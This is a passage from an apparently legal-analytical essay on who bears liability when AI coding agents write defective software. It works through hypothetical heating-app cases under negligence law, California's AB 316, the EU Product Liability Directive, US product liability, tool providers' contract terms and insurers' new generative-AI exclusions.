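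If he is right, releasing unread code is not careless in itself. A court would have to ask how much effort reading the code would have taken, what it would have caught, and whether another check did the same job. In case B, one number determines whether the radiators burn people, and checking it takes a minute. In case A, a test that logs in as one tenant and requests another's bill would have worked as well as reading the code. But the firm's agent wrote its own tests and left that one out, and Seemann thinks missing tests are the most common mistake in test-based development. A firm cannot defend itself by showing that its code passed many tests if none of them covered the danger.

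*The T.J. Hooper* may also come to matter for automated security checks. The radios in that case were a new device that the trade had been slow to adopt. As automated checks become cheap and reliable, a claimant could use the case against a firm that never runs them, even if its staff read all its code.

### Treating programmers as professionals

When a doctor or lawyer is sued for negligence, the jury may ask only whether the defendant followed practices that the profession accepts, not decide for itself what would have been reasonable. This is the customary care standard, and a claim under it is a malpractice claim. According to Choi's column, every US court that has considered the question has refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading decision, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge listed the features of a profession, including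 long formal training, compulsory licences and a system for disciplining members. Kaner (1996) counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the United States up to then, depending on the definition.

In *Software as a Profession*, Choi argues that an occupation needs the customary standard of care when bad outcomes are unavoidable, they stem from real uncertainty about the right method, and society cannot do without the work. He thinks licences and diplomas are the wrong test. In his view, software meets all three conditions. Any large program contains errors despite careful design and testing, and even the best practices offer little assurance. Liability under the ordinary standard seems almost random to him, since any mistake looks careless once somebody has found it. Sharma (2025) points out that Choi would leave the change to malpractice suits and does not propose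 that programmers first become a formal profession.

Programmers might object that personal liability would scare them out of releasing anything, that code is speech, or that nobody can fairly single out one member of a team. Choi replies that any software liability would meet the same objections. He adds that doctors and lawyers also work in teams, and that it is easier to trace who did what in software than in medicine. The point about tracing has weakened since 2020, because a project's records may now name a developer who only wrote three sentences of instructions, or who committed an agent's code as their own.

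More seriously, the customary standard would remove the power that Hand used in 1932. Nearly all towing companies left radios to their crews, so a jury bound by custom would have had to excuse the loss of the barges. If most firms stop reading AI-written code, such a jury would have to accept that too. Choi expects malpractice suits to push programmers into agreeing on minimum practices. That could happen, but ways of working with agents change within months, so courts would have little settled custom to apply. His theory also implies that the special status might not last. Courts have become less deferential towards architects and engineers as building science has made safety more predictable, and the same could happen with software.

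Professional status would let the landlord company in case C sue in negligence for purely financial loss, as clients of professionals can. The economic loss rule now blocks that claim. People who are not clients would gain less. The Texas Supreme Court, for example, applied the rule against a building contractor that wanted compensation from the project's architect for delays.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) instead favoured strict liability, for the time being, for people who train AI models. He argued that society did not yet depend on their services and that experts would probably come to agree on common methods. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which law scholars discuss each other's work, agreed about the near term. A programmer who directs a coding agent falls between software developers and people who train models. The programmer is still developing software, but the model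 now makes many of the judgements that Choi wanted the law to respect.

### Blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In case B, the firm could not argue that nobody there was careless because the agent chose 80 degrees by itself.

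In June 2025 the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

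AB 316 leaves most of a negligence case as it was, and the claimant still has to prove every element. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The Senate amended the text in September 2025 to clarify the point, according to a later California Legislature analysis of *AB 316* (2025). The final law expressly allows such evidence, so the firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake, or that the tool provider should bear part of the loss.

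In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make proof easier for claimants. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. A tenant suing the heating firm would have had to persuade the court that the agent's code counted as such an output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

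Some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of them, Brando Benifei, in October 2026 about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In the same programme, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said that Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss had also spoken publicly about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The argument was prompted by reported incidents in which agents affected outside organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. Rules written in response to those incidents would target model developers and might do little for a tenant with a burned arm.

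## Liability without fault for defective software

In the European Union, the tenant with the burned arm will soon have an easier claim. From 9 December 2026, a company that releases defective software will have to compensate anyone the software injures, even if nobody at the company was careless. This rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive. Each member state has to write the directive's rules into its own law.

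The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which would have left out products released on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. If the heating app first went on sale in 2025, the tenant would have to rely on the old law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. A big enough update could bring an older app under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Adding radiator control to an app that used to show only bills would probably qualify, since it gives the app a new purpose and a new way to hurt people.

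### What counts as a product, and who made it

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product, along with electricity and raw materials. According to recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles, it makes no difference whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. The heating app therefore counts as a product, including the part that runs on the firm's servers.

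Under recital 13, information is not a product, and information includes e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software". A textbook with a faulty programming example is therefore not a defective product. Source code, whether a programmer or an agent writes it, can hurt somebody only when a computer runs it. The exclusion does not help the heating firm, which supplies a working program, but it may help the companies whose models write the code.

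A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has others design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. The firm is the app's manufacturer even if an agent wrote every line. If the landlord company offers the app to tenants under its own brand, it also becomes a manufacturer, although it has never seen the code. A business that buys an app, has an agent substantially rework it and releases the result becomes a manufacturer too.

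If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Distributors are liable only if they cannot name someone higher up the supply chain within a month. The same applies to online marketplaces that lead an average consumer to believe the product is their own.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an AI-written thermostat program on GitHub is not liable under it. The exemption ends if the volunteer charges for the software or collects personal data for most purposes other than improving it. If the heating firm builds the volunteer's program into its paid app, the firm, not the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects. Agents routinely add free libraries to the programs they write, so a firm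 may have to pay for mistakes that neither its staff nor its agent made.

### Which victims can claim

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The table applies these limits to the heating app.

| What happens | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Case B: a radiator burns a tenant's arm | Yes | Personal injury |
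| Case A: a tenant collects the neighbours' addresses | No | A leak does not destroy data, and a breach of privacy is not enough by itself |
| Case A, if a violent former partner then finds and injures a tenant | Possibly | Personal injury, but the tenant must prove that the defect caused it |
| Case C: an update wipes the landlord company's billing records | No | The victim is a company, and the data are business data |
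| An update wipes a tenant's private files | Yes, if restoring them costs money | Private data |
| The heating fails, a pipe bursts and the tenant's furniture is ruined | Yes | Property not used only for work |

In case B the tenant can recover medical bills and lost wages, plus compensation for pain as far as national law allows. The victims in case A need another law, most obviously the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which the directive does not affect. A tenant who develops a medically recognised psychological illness after the leak might still have a claim under the directive, because Article 6 counts such illness as personal injury.

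The landlord company in case C can rely only on its contract and on negligence. A private person who lets out three flats would be in the same position, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. The directive treats property more generously and covers a laptop that a tenant uses for both work and films. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

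Because of these limits, the directive would have given little or nothing to the victims of the Replit and Lovable incidents, which involved data and no reported injuries.

### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Courts must assess what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim hoped for. They consider the product's foreseeable use, including some careless use, as well as its users and the other products it connects to. A bills page that shows the wrong month is annoying but not defective in this sense. A heating app that lets radiators in family flats reach 80 degrees is probably defective, and a warning in the app that radiators may be hot would not be enough for the firm to avoid liability.

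Because liability is strict, a firm owes the same compensation for burns caused by the 80-degree limit whether it read every line of the code or none. Paying a reviewer is still worthwhile if the review prevents enough burns, but the firm cannot use the review as a defense.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence for defects in software, including updates, as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which it does if it can still send updates. If the app is safe at first and an update in March raises the limit from 50 to 80 degrees, the firm is liable, even if the error arose because the tool provider switched to a different model in February.

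The firm is also liable if it fails to send an update that the app needs to stay safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates (recital 51), but a firm that abandons its app must pay compensation if someone is hurt as a result. The court can reduce the compensation if the tenant negligently ignored an update that would have prevented the burn. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, and a substantial modification starts a new period.

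### Proving the defect

The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and most of the evidence is in the firm's files. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the firm disclose relevant evidence. In case B that might include the firm's instructions to the agent, the agent's session records, the test results and the temperatures the app recorded. The court has to keep the demand proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can order the firm to present technical material in an understandable form. If the firm refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the app was defective.

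This duty covers only evidence the firm has. The directive contains no general duty to keep an agent's session records, so a firm that deletes them has none to hand over, though it may later need them to defend itself.

Courts also presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, such as the security rules of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. If the harm is typical of the defect, courts presume that the defect caused it. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

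The last presumption helps claimants who would find it excessively difficult to prove their case because a product is technically complex. They need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and under recital 48 they do not have to explain how an AI system works. The rule will matter most for products that contain AI. The heating app, however, is ordinary code, and the tenant only needs to show what it did to the radiator. The agent's reason for choosing 80 degrees does not matter, whereas fault would still have been part of the case under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

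### Defences and contract terms

The main defence left to the firm is the state-of-the-art defence, also called the development risk defence. The firm has to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the firm itself knew. The defence does not help a firm that released unread code. Anyone could have read the number 80 in the code, and a thermometer would have revealed the problem.

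Better tools will narrow the defence further. Once an automated checker can find a kind of flaw, that flaw is discoverable, however few firms use the checker. Because the defence also covers the period when the manufacturer controls the product, a firm may become liable for a flaw two years after release even if nobody could have found it at release.

The firm cannot protect itself with its terms of use either. Article 15 forbids any contract term or national law that limits or excludes liability towards the injured person, and recital 56 rules out financial ceilings. A cap like the one CrowdStrike is relying on against Delta would not limit the burned tenant's claim. Businesses may still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the loss.

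### Whether the model is a component of the app

Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If a code-generating model is a component of the heating app, the tenant could sue the model developer, which has far more money than a firm of twelve people. No court has decided whether such a model counts as a component. The new rules do not apply yet, and the first cases will take time.

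Article 4 defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, including raw materials and related services, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as the supply of live traffic data to a navigation system. If the heating app had a chat window that sent tenants' questions to an AI model, the model would almost certainly be a component, because the chat window could not work without it.

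A coding model is different because it finishes its work before any tenant installs the app. The app contains no part of the model and would keep running if the model developer closed down. The model looks more like a lathe, which is not a component of the chairs a carpenter makes with it.

The tenant's lawyer would therefore focus on the code the model wrote, which is an intangible item that the firm did build into the app. If a freelance programmer had sold the firm a finished module for controlling radiators, the module would be a component and the freelancer its manufacturer. Recital 36 supports holding every manufacturer involved in production liable for defects in what it supplied, and recital 3 calls for the same level of protection whatever the technology.

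The model developer would reply that it delivered only source code, which recital 13 excludes from product liability, and that the firm turned this code into a working program. But the definition of a component covers "any item" and does not require the item to be a product. Recital 36 also implies that some components are not products, because it allows claims against the maker of a component added outside the manufacturer's control only where "the component itself is a product".

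Even if the code is a component, Article 11 protects its maker when the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the instructions of the company that ordered the component. A model developer could often use this defence, since many flaws in AI-written code come from incomplete requests. The defence would be weaker in case B, where the developer asked the agent for a safe temperature and it chose a dangerous one.

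The tenant could also argue that the coding agent is itself a defective product, rather than a defective component. An agent is software, recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and Article 5 does not require the victim to have used the product. The tenant would have to show that the public is entitled to expect a coding agent not to set dangerous temperatures, and that this failure caused the burn. The lighter standard of proof for complex technology would help here. The model developer could not reduce what it owes by arguing that the firm should have noticed, because Article 13 bars reductions for the acts and omissions of third parties.

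The lathe comparison is convincing for the model itself. The arguments about the code and about the agent as a product are unsettled, and a court that wanted to hold a wealthy defendant liable could find support for either argument in the text.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Many member states will miss the deadline of 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve states had drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

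Germany has since followed. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag, the German parliament, would vote on the law on 8 October. The governing coalition confirmed that it had passed in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) told German app users in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules apply to apps and AI systems from 9 December.

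Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Januschewsky, a communications specialist who builds software with Claude Code, is about to test an email app with its first outside users. He thinks the new liability rules matter more than the EU AI Act for small businesses like his.

A tenant in a country that misses the deadline cannot sue the firm under the directive, since it has no direct effect between private parties. The tenant would have to use existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

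National versions will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares the laws and drafts. Nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, keep the state-of-the-art defence, while Finland's draft omits it. Denmark would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from its records, while Finland would limit courts to evidence that already exists. Reed Smith noticed that Finland and Sweden use milder wording than the directive for a claimant's "excessive difficulties", which may make that presumption easier to use there. The directive does not clearly permit the milder wording, so the EU's courts may have to settle the question.

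### Software as a product in American law

American states have also long held sellers of defective products liable for injuries without proof of carelessness, but courts there have typically treated software as a service. For that reason, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, calls it unclear whether this strict liability will apply to language models. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two lawyers, see courts moving towards treating software as a product.

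The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and she claimed that the app's design was defective. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so cannot be a product. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Mondaq's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that the court treated the app as a product only for alleged defects in its design, not for the ideas and expressions in it.

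According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court followed the reasoning of earlier rulings on social media. More than 2,200 cases against social media companies were active before a federal court in northern California in February 2026. In a March 2025 ruling described by the law firm McGuireWoods, the California court considered how a platform functions rather than whether it is tangible, and let claims of negligent design proceed.

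AI companies still dispute that chatbots are products. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google made a similar argument about chatbot answers in May 2026, after a father sued over his son's suicide, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted complaints by eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in one week of October, on a range of grounds.

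The heating app is an easier case than a chatbot. It controls radiators and expresses no ideas, so a court that asks what software does could readily call it a product. But these are early trial court rulings on which claims could go ahead, and they do not bind other courts.

*Garcia* also raised the component question in American law. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses whether a developer such as Google can be liable as a component maker when its language model becomes part of a larger system. Because Character.AI's chatbots run on a language model, a ruling on that point would not settle whether a developer is liable when its model only wrote the software's code.

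Americans in cases A and C would struggle to win even if software were a product. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, a comment in a Michigan law journal, gives the economic loss rule as one reason. Courts also find it hard to apply the test for defective design to complex devices, and the direct cause of a data theft is usually a criminal. In the EU, by contrast, Article 13 provides that a hacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

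Many American reformers would create a new security duty that makes developers pay for vulnerabilities hackers exploit but not for other flaws. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) criticises these proposals. In the heating app example, such a law could help the tenants in case A but not the one with the burned arm, because a badly chosen temperature is not a flaw that hackers can exploit.

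In an article for Lawfare's *Security by Design* project, the law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky proposed products liability, which they call the defect model, as the basis for the federal liability rules that the Biden administration was considering for insecure software. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), they think it is a better foundation than negligence, partly because it gives companies better incentives and helps with the gap in knowledge between makers and users. Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related case for AI products.

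Under a defect model, the court examines the program instead of the programmers' conduct. American courts often call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. The tenant in case B would point to a limit of 50 degrees, which costs nothing extra. In case A, the alternative is a page with an access check. Neither tenant has to find out who at the firm approved the change or whether anyone read it. This cost comparison uses some of Hand's reasoning about the barge, so American strict liability for bad designs is less strict than its name suggests.

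### The case for strict liability and the case against

A maker can spread a loss that would ruin one victim. Suppose the heating app runs in 5,000 flats at €60 a year and, despite the maker's good care, causes one serious burn every five years at a cost of €150,000. The burns cost an average of €30,000 a year, or €6 per flat, which is a tenth of the price. Without compensation, one tenant would bear the full €150,000. According to Recital 2 of the directive, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share out the risks of modern technology fairly.

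The other main argument for strict liability is that fault is hard to prove, and AI makes it harder. In a negligence case the tenant has to reconstruct how the firm built the app, but the instruction to the model may have been three sentences long, the model may have changed since, and perhaps nobody read the code. Under strict liability, the tenant does not have to prove fault if the app was dangerous.

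Strict liability also compensates victims who receive nothing under Hand's test because the review that the firm skipped would have cost more than it saved. The firm would still skip the review, but it would have to pay for the harm and so consider whether the app was worth releasing at all.

Opponents say that this burden falls hardest on small firms. A large company can insure itself and keep a legal department, while one serious burn could put a firm of twelve out of business. Removing the old €500 threshold for property damage, which Januschewsky mentions, also allows many small claims. The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, accepted that the law needed modernising but objected that the disclosure rules endanger trade secrets. It also warned that collective lawsuits with outside funding would put German companies at a disadvantage.

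Software also has a problem of scale, because every copy has the same defect and one faulty update can hurt people in thousands of flats on the same night. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that most American proposals focus on when a developer should be liable and neglect what happens after a court finds it liable. If firms cannot predict the damages they will owe, some will not release software that would have done far more good than harm. Makers of free apps are the most exposed because they cannot raise prices to cover damages.

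The directive addresses part of this. It excludes purely financial losses and the loss of business data, the most likely results of a software failure, so a firm that makes accounting software faces little liability under it. It also exempts volunteers. A small firm that supplies software to a larger manufacturer, such as a boiler maker, can also have the manufacturer agree not to recover the cost of a claim from it. Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

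The remaining burden falls mainly on software that can injure people or damage their homes. The argument for strict liability for that software is strong if insurers will cover small makers at a reasonable price, but nobody knows yet whether they will. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on the availability of insurance.

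## How losses are divided between the deployer and the maker of the model

If a court orders the heating firm to pay the burned tenant €150,000, the firm will want to recover some of the money from its insurer, or from the company whose agent chose 80 degrees. Its chances depend mostly on contracts it accepted before the accident.

### The terms of coding tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine coding tools, including Copilot, Cursor, Claude and Replit, as they stood in February 2026. The providers consistently gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. They widely disclaimed warranties, which are promises that a product will work, and some capped what they would pay. Some demanded an indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's costs if somebody else sues. Replit's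 users must cover any loss that their use of the platform causes Replit, and JetBrains' users must defend JetBrains against claims over their inputs and outputs.

Treude thinks this division made sense when the tool was a sophisticated autocomplete and a person did most of the work. Agents do much more on their own, yet the terms treat everything an agent does as the user's act. He wants records that show who started a change, who approved the plan and who released the result. He also notes that developers may see their obligations only when they open an account.

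OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what its "agentic features" do on their behalf. Customers must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences.

Three other companies' current terms differ mainly in how much risk they shift to the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to judge whether output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. GitHub requires users to review, test and validate all AI output before using it. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a user who lets the tool run code without confirmation accepts all the resulting risks, including data loss and security vulnerabilities.

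| Provider | What it will pay the customer | What the customer must indemnify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At most the last 12 months' fees, and nothing for lost profits or data | Claims over the customer's inputs or over prohibited uses |
| GitHub | Nothing for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses | Any claim arising from the customer's use, including claims over output in the customer's products |
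| Anysphere | At most the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is more, and nothing for indirect losses | Claims over misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, and inputs that infringe other people's rights |

Larger customers often have different contracts. Anysphere signs master agreements with some companies, and businesses that license GitHub's AI services directly get separate terms, according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*.

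Suppose the heating firm pays €800 a month for its agent. Anthropic's liability cap would be €9,600 and Anysphere's €4,800, which are 6% and 3% of what the firm owes the tenant. Even that much would be hard to recover, because the firm would have to show that the provider had broken an obligation, and both companies supply their output "as is", without promising that it works.

These terms don't bind the tenant, who never agreed to them. But if the tenant sued GitHub instead of the firm and won, GitHub could use its indemnity to recover the damages from the firm. A law that lets victims sue the model developer may not change who ultimately pays unless it also restricts such clauses. Such a law does protect victims when the deployer is bankrupt.

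### Copyright claims and defects

Providers do accept one kind of risk, which is intellectual property claims over their models' output. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against claims that its output infringes somebody's intellectual property, and its liability cap does not apply to that promise. OpenAI makes a similar promise to its Enterprise customers and to customers who build its models into their own products. Copyright is the most common subject of the indemnities AI companies offer, according to *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* in Communications of the ACM.

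These promises have large exceptions. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer modified the output, combined it with other companies' products, or ignored OpenAI's filters. Anthropic's does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes or combinations. A firm that builds an agent's code into an app usually changes the code and combines it with other products.

AI vendors are less likely than other sellers of online software to promise that their product will match its documentation. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses data from the contract certification company TermScout, found this warranty in 17% of AI vendors' contracts and 42% of the others. Liability caps were nearly as common among the other sellers (81%) as among AI vendors (88%). About a third of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.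 The sample covers AI products of all kinds, and coding tools may differ.

A customer with bargaining power can ask the vendor for an indemnity for inaccurate outputs. National Law Review suggests this request but warns that the vendor may refuse. The customer can then use the refusal to negotiate for help with detecting errors or for human checks.

It is reasonable to treat copied code and defects differently. A customer cannot inspect the training data, so it has little chance of noticing that a passage of code copies someone else's, while the model's developer chose the data. Defects depend partly on what the customer builds, so a provider that insured its customers against all defects would be accepting responsibility for boilers and payroll systems it knows nothing about. But some defects depend very little on what the customer builds, and the terms don't treat them separately.

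### Contracts for software made with AI

The heating firm is also a seller, and the landlord company will want promises from it. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis on contracts where the seller uses AI to do the work, finds that the market has not settled on one approach. Customers argue that the seller chose to use AI and should be as responsible for the AI's mistakes as for an employee's. Sellers reply that the results depend on what the customer tells them, and that their fees are too small to justify open-ended liability.

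Morgan Lewis recommends dividing losses according to control. The seller is responsible for the code as delivered, including any vulnerability in it. The customer is responsible for the information it supplied and for what it does with the code later, such as changing it without retesting it. For ordinary defects, the seller first corrects the work and then pays damages up to a general cap. The contract can set higher caps for data protection or intellectual property.

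Under such a contract the firm would have to pay in case C, because its update wiped the billing records. In case B, if the landlord company had supplied the figure of 80 degrees, the contract would make that company bear the loss from the burn, although the tenant could still sue the firm.

The firm therefore promises its customer working software without receiving the same promise from its tool provider. A large software company can negotiate both contracts, but a twelve-person firm probably accepts the provider's standard terms and the customer's demands.

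### What insurers have stopped covering

American businesses usually buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when their work or products injure people or damage property. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related accidents like any others. The Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts the standard forms most American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for AI in January 2026.

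The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) if generative AI caused them. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The form most relevant to software, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to insurance for products and completed work. It removes cover for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content, including code. Verisk based the definition on ones from government sources and the state insurance regulators' association, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

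Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that insurers are worried because AI can turn one isolated error into thousands of identical claims, and because there is little history of losses from which to calculate a price. He compares the change to the one twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for hacking, excluded those losses, and then sold separate cyber policies.

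Insurers adopted the exclusions quickly. By April, W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the new forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. He also cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-year. That figure does not show how many businesses hold an affected policy. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal that insurers were moving very quickly to limit their exposure (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

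If the heating firm's policy has the exclusion, case B becomes a dispute about the words "arising out of." The insurer would argue that the burn arose out of generative AI because an AI chose the temperature. The firm would reply that the burn arose out of its app, an ordinary program with no AI in it, and that the model had finished its work months earlier. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. Lyons expects new disputes of this kind. If insurers win them, the exclusion could defeat many software claims, since most software firms now use AI to write some of their code.

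General liability insurance was never much use in cases A and C, because standard policies do not treat data as property. For those cases, a firm needs cyber insurance, which can cover data breaches, or technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which can cover liability for software errors, according to the law firm Fenwick. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading to errors-and-omissions policies too. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement for the excluded cover among policies from state-licensed insurers, known as admitted products. Other insurers can still sell cover, but customers usually have less protection if the insurer fails.

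### The cheapest cost avoider

So contracts leave most of the loss with the deployer, and insurers are becoming less willing to share it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, need not have done anything wrong. Because it must pay for accidents, it will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate.

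A firm of twelve cannot bargain with Anthropic, and the tenant cannot bargain with either of them. If everyone could bargain easily, it would matter little where the law first put the loss, because the parties would pay whoever could best prevent it to do so. The provider's standard terms might then be evidence that deployers can prevent losses at the lowest cost.

One argument for making the deployer pay is that it knows what the software is for. The heating firm knows that families live in the flats and that the radiators have no covers, but the model was given only a few sentences about a safe temperature. The firm could have written a better instruction with almost no effort.

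The deployer also chooses the tests and decides when to release, so it has a chance to catch every defect. Nobody else can hold back a version that isn't ready. This argument is strong for software companies, but control over the release helps only if the deployer can recognise a defect. Many people who build applications on sites like Lovable could not recognise a missing access check if they saw the code. The agents that Deng and colleagues tested sometimes delivered insecure code despite mentioning the risk. A tool provider could make its agent stop and ask the user in such cases, which would be far cheaper than teaching every user about security.

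The argument for making the model developer pay is that it sees the same failure across many customers and can fix it once, though it only partly sees those failures. Anthropic may not train its models on its business customers' data, and no developer automatically hears about a burned arm in a flat. The firm that deployed the software hears about it, but may have no reason to think other firms have the same problem.

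However, a developer can give its model the same request a thousand times and count the failures, which finds repeated mistakes without watching its customers. Deng and colleagues did something similar without access to OpenAI's records. Providers already know that their tools repeat themselves. Anysphere, for example, warns customers that Cursor may give others the same suggestions.

The claim that one company can fix a problem for everyone has better support. For example, Replit's plan to separate development databases from live ones would protect all its customers at once. Customers could have separated the databases themselves, but many would not have thought of it. Replit provided the tool, so among the suppliers, the cheapest avoider may be the company that sells the tool rather than the one that trained the model.

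### One mistake in thousands of apps

The two claims can be tested on a mistake that one model repeats. Suppose 5,000 firms each send the same model a short request for a page where customers can look up their bills. For short requests, the model leaves out the access check 26% of the time, so 1,300 apps have the flaw. The model's developer could spend €200,000 on writing and testing standing security instructions that lower the rate to 12%. Alternatively, each firm could spend €500 on a security review that catches 80% of the flaws. The 26% and 12% rates are close to those Deng and colleagues measured, and the other figures are invented.

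| Who acts | Cost | Flaws prevented | Flaws left | Cost per flaw prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | 0 | 1,300 | |
| The developer alone | €200,000 | 700 | 600 | about €290 |
| The firms alone | €2.5 million | 1,040 | 260 | about €2,400 |
| The firms, after the developer has acted | another €2.5 million | another 480 | 120 | about €5,200 |

The developer prevents each flaw for about an eighth of what the firms pay, although the firms together prevent more flaws. If a flaw causes €4,000 of harm on average, the firms' reviews are worth buying only if the developer does nothing. If the average harm is €10,000, both the developer and the firms should act.

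Under the current contracts, the developer has little reason to spend the €200,000, because the firms and their customers bear the losses. It would gain only if buyers noticed that its model made fewer mistakes and chose it for that reason. Published comparisons could help buyers notice this, but a small firm that can't judge its own code is unlikely to study them.

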